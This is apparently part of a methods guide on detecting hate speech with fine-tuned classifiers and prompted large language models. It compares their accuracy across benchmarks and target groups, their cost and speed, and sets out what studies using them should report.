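In the full, harder task, a model had to choose between "not hateful" and four kinds of hate in posts with unfamiliar groups (such as Mongolians, veterans and pregnant women), unfamiliar phrases or both. The best score rose only from 46.9% to 50.3% when synthetic posts replaced three quarters of the training data. An expert who checked a sample of the test judged 76% of its labels correct, so even a perfect model would have lost points. The synthetic posts work best as a supplement, since training on them alone lowered scores on real posts by nearly 30 points.

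*PersonaHate* suggests that training on examples about many groups helps a model detect hate against each one. On the 12 groups that a small Qwen model handled worst, its average F1 was 0.281 without training, 0.556 after training on examples of the group in question, and 0.799 after training on the full set covering 34 groups. For hate against women, the scores were 0.233, 0.552 and 0.796. Much of the last gain may come from having 34 times as many examples. For another model trained on a fixed number of 10,000 examples, increasing the coverage from five groups to 34 added between two and seven points, depending on which of the paper's inconsistent figures is right.

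### Asking a large language model

Users can detect hate speech with a large language model without having their own hate-speech dataset. They send the model the text and a question such as "Is this hate speech?", usually with a definition. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard are language models fine-tuned to screen text against a fixed list of harms.

*PersonaHate* compared many of these systems with Cardiff's 13-dataset model on four benchmarks. Cardiff's average F1 was 0.785 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.786, but Cardiff's model had trained on three of the four benchmarks. The fourth, the machine-written texts from *HateBench*, gives a fairer comparison. The second column of the table shows results on posts about topics that emerged after most datasets were made, such as masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine.

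| F1 for hate | *HateBench* texts | Emerging topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.892 | 0.698 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.890 | 0.588 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.884 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 0.878 | 0.683 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0.843 | 0.487 |
| Cardiff's 13-dataset model | 0.827 | 0.611 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion weights | 0.610 | 0.452 |

Most of the large models beat Cardiff's by five to seven points on the *HateBench* texts. On the emerging topics they were often worse, and the ranking has little to do with how new or powerful a model is. The definition of hate speech is probably part of the reason. Some of these posts attack people for wearing masks, and a model that reserves "hate speech" for attacks on protected groups won't flag them. Fine-tuning on just 540 machine-written examples about the topics raised the score of Cardiff's model from 0.611 to 0.727,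 higher than all the commercial systems.

The choice of system can also change how much hate a researcher finds in the same data. A 2025 study by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, cited in Wang and Song's *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), found that systems based on large language models label identical content differently, especially when it concerns certain groups. In *PersonaHate*, six systems labelled the same 14,385 posts from HateXplain, of which people had labelled about 43% as hateful. Calculated from the published precision and recall, the share of posts flagged was about 45% for OpenAI's moderation model, 53% for Llama Guard 3 and 68% for GPT-4o-mini.

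The wording of the instruction also affects a large language model's scores. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions to eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3. Rephrasing the instruction typically moved a model's average hate probability over the whole test set by 0.06 to 0.10, and by 0.22 for the smallest Gemma. Giving the model a political persona had a modest effect of similar size. A shift of 0.06 is large when hate makes up only 1% of the collection being measured.

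### Which groups the large models miss

Llama Guard 3 has an overall F1 of 0.855 on the *HateBench* texts, but *PersonaHate* reports an F1 of 0.896 for hate about religion and 0.783 for hate about sexuality. Recall is 85% for religion and 73% for sexuality. F1 varies more between individual groups, from 0.928 for Christians to 0.635 for straight people.

The model's low score for sexuality doesn't necessarily mean that it misses hate against gay people. In Jin and colleagues' test, it found 99% of that hate. The category also includes attacks on straight people, which some definitions don't treat as hate speech. It is safer to check the result for a specific group than to rely on the result for a whole category.

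In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four newer models from Chinese companies on HateCheck, including its matched sentences. The models were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences they classified correctly, was between 0.953 and 0.966. They did far better than the systems tested in 2020. For example, MiniMax correctly classified 84% of the counter speech that quotes hate, compared with 16% for Perspective.

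Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women (nearly 10%), but about 1.5% of the same sentences when they were about the other groups. The difference between the miss rate for women and the rate for the other groups was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax missed almost nothing about any group, so the problem is not inherent in large language models.

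The models also had to explain their answers. Hy4's explanation for "I really can't stand women like you" was that it expressed personal dislike of an individual. With "trans people" in place of "women", the explanation was that the sentence targeted a group. Hy4's explanations changed in this way in 22 of the 30 sentence patterns where it missed the version about women but caught a version about another group. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but the pattern is consistent enough to be useful. Most of HatEval's misogynous tweets attack one particular woman, so a model that treats such attacks as personal dislike could miss much of what HatEval counts as hate.

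Adding a definition to the instruction didn't solve this. Wang and Song used HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants when it was added. Its gap for them grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and some of its answers included the explanation that immigrants were not on the list. When replacing a HatEval model with a prompted one, it therefore makes sense to name immigrants in the definition and test whether that helps.

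Matched templates are an easy test. Debevc and colleagues used a harder one with ten target groups. The table gives recall for four of the eight models they tested, averaged over 30 ways of asking the question.

| Recall, % | Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | Qwen 3, 4 billion | Qwen 3, 14 billion | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 96 | 52 | 70 | 93 |
| Jews | 85 | 32 | 52 | 74 |
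| Latinos | 83 | 32 | 54 | 77 |
| Black people | 80 | 30 | 52 | 78 |
| Asians | 73 | 29 | 48 | 71 |
| Muslims | 69 | 24 | 38 | 64 |
| White people | 69 | 34 | 44 | 66 |
| Men | 68 | 41 | 50 | 68 |
| Christians | 60 | 29 | 35 | 57 |
| Women | 59 | 31 | 42 | 64 |

High recall here often comes with many false alarms. Half of the test texts are hateful. If that is also true for each group, the largest Gemma flagged about two thirds of the harmless texts about LGBTQ+ people. Flagging every text would then give an F1 of 0.67. This Gemma was the best model for nine of the ten groups, but it scored below 0.67 for six of them.

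The chance that a model scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one doesn't depend on the threshold. Averaged over the eight models, it was 69% for texts about LGBTQ+ people and 57% for texts about women, the lowest of the ten groups; guessing would give 50%. Models did worst or nearly worst on texts about women in this test, in Wang and Song's, and in Jin and colleagues', although the three used different models and texts. The leading American models may do better, but someone studying misogyny shouldn't assume so.

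### Cost, speed and versions

Small classifiers are much faster than large language models. *PersonaHate* timed one with 184 million weights at 520 texts a second on a single graphics processor, about 11 times the speed of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights and 96 times the speed of Claude Opus 4.6. At those rates, a million tweets would take the classifier half an hour, Qwen3 six hours and Claude just over two days. Sending many requests at once shortens the wait for a commercial model but doesn't lower the bill.

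Large language models can be inexpensive to use. The same project sent about 466,000 prompts to three low-priced commercial models for around $120, or roughly $260 per million prompts. Those prompts asked for answers of two or three sentences, so yes-or-no answers should cost less. The most capable models cost more, and they were not reliably better at this task on the benchmarks above.

Repeating a result is harder with a hosted model, because the company that runs it can change or withdraw it. Perspective, for example, will close at the end of December 2026, and after that nobody will be able to rerun the many studies that used it. Zheng and colleagues describe OpenAI's moderation model as needing continuous training to keep up with new hate, so the 29% error rate they measured may no longer hold. A downloaded model, whether Cardiff's or a large one such as Qwen3, stays the same for as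 long as the user keeps the file.

For a few thousand posts, a large model with downloadable weights and a definition of hate speech that names every relevant group is probably the best start. For millions of posts, a small classifier is more practical, and a large model can help to train it. In *PersonaHate*, a small model trained only on texts that language models had written and labelled reached an average F1 of 0.775, about one point below Claude Opus 4.6. People who checked 400 of the texts agreed with 87% of the labels. Using a large model to label real posts from the user's own collection should work better, but the small model will then learn the large one's systematic errors, such as any tendency to treat abuse of a woman as a private quarrel.

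A prompted model may also provide no usable hate score. Some systems return only a label, and a confidence level written in a model's answer can be misleading. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 90% for 84% of its wrong answers. Choosing a threshold requires a model that returns probabilities, and the user still needs to check their calibration.

### What to report

Readers can judge a result from any of these systems only if they know how the user obtained it. A report should include:

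- **Model and version:** the exact name and the date of download or use. For a prompted model, add the full instruction and the settings.
- **Training target:** the groups and the definition of hate that the labels covered, or the definition in the instruction.
- **Threshold:** its value, the reason for choosing it, and how the user cleaned the text before scoring.
- **Local error rates:** how many texts from the user's own collection people labelled, who those people were, and how often the model was wrong in each direction.
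- **Results by group:** recall and false-positive rate for each group that matters to the conclusion, with the number of texts behind each figure.

Wang and Song recommend measuring results by group on matched sentences. They also suggest running several models and reading the texts that all of them get "wrong". Their own test found 26 such texts, and 24 of them abused individuals or groups that aren't protected, such as "You are human garbage". All four models classified these 24 as hate speech and HateCheck doesn't, so the disagreement is about the definition of hate speech, and a better model wouldn't remove it.

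A report can give the local error rates briefly. Suppose Cardiff's newer model flags 2,000 of 200,000 posts at a threshold of 0.5. People label 300 of the flagged posts and find 174 hateful, so precision is 58% (95% confidence interval 52% to 63%). They also label 1,000 of the unflagged posts and find 6 hateful, or 0.6% (0.3% to 1.3%). At those rates, about 1,160 of the flagged posts and 1,190 of the unflagged posts are hateful, so the model flagged roughly half of the hateful posts. Because the rate among unflagged posts is uncertain, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and the report should include that range.
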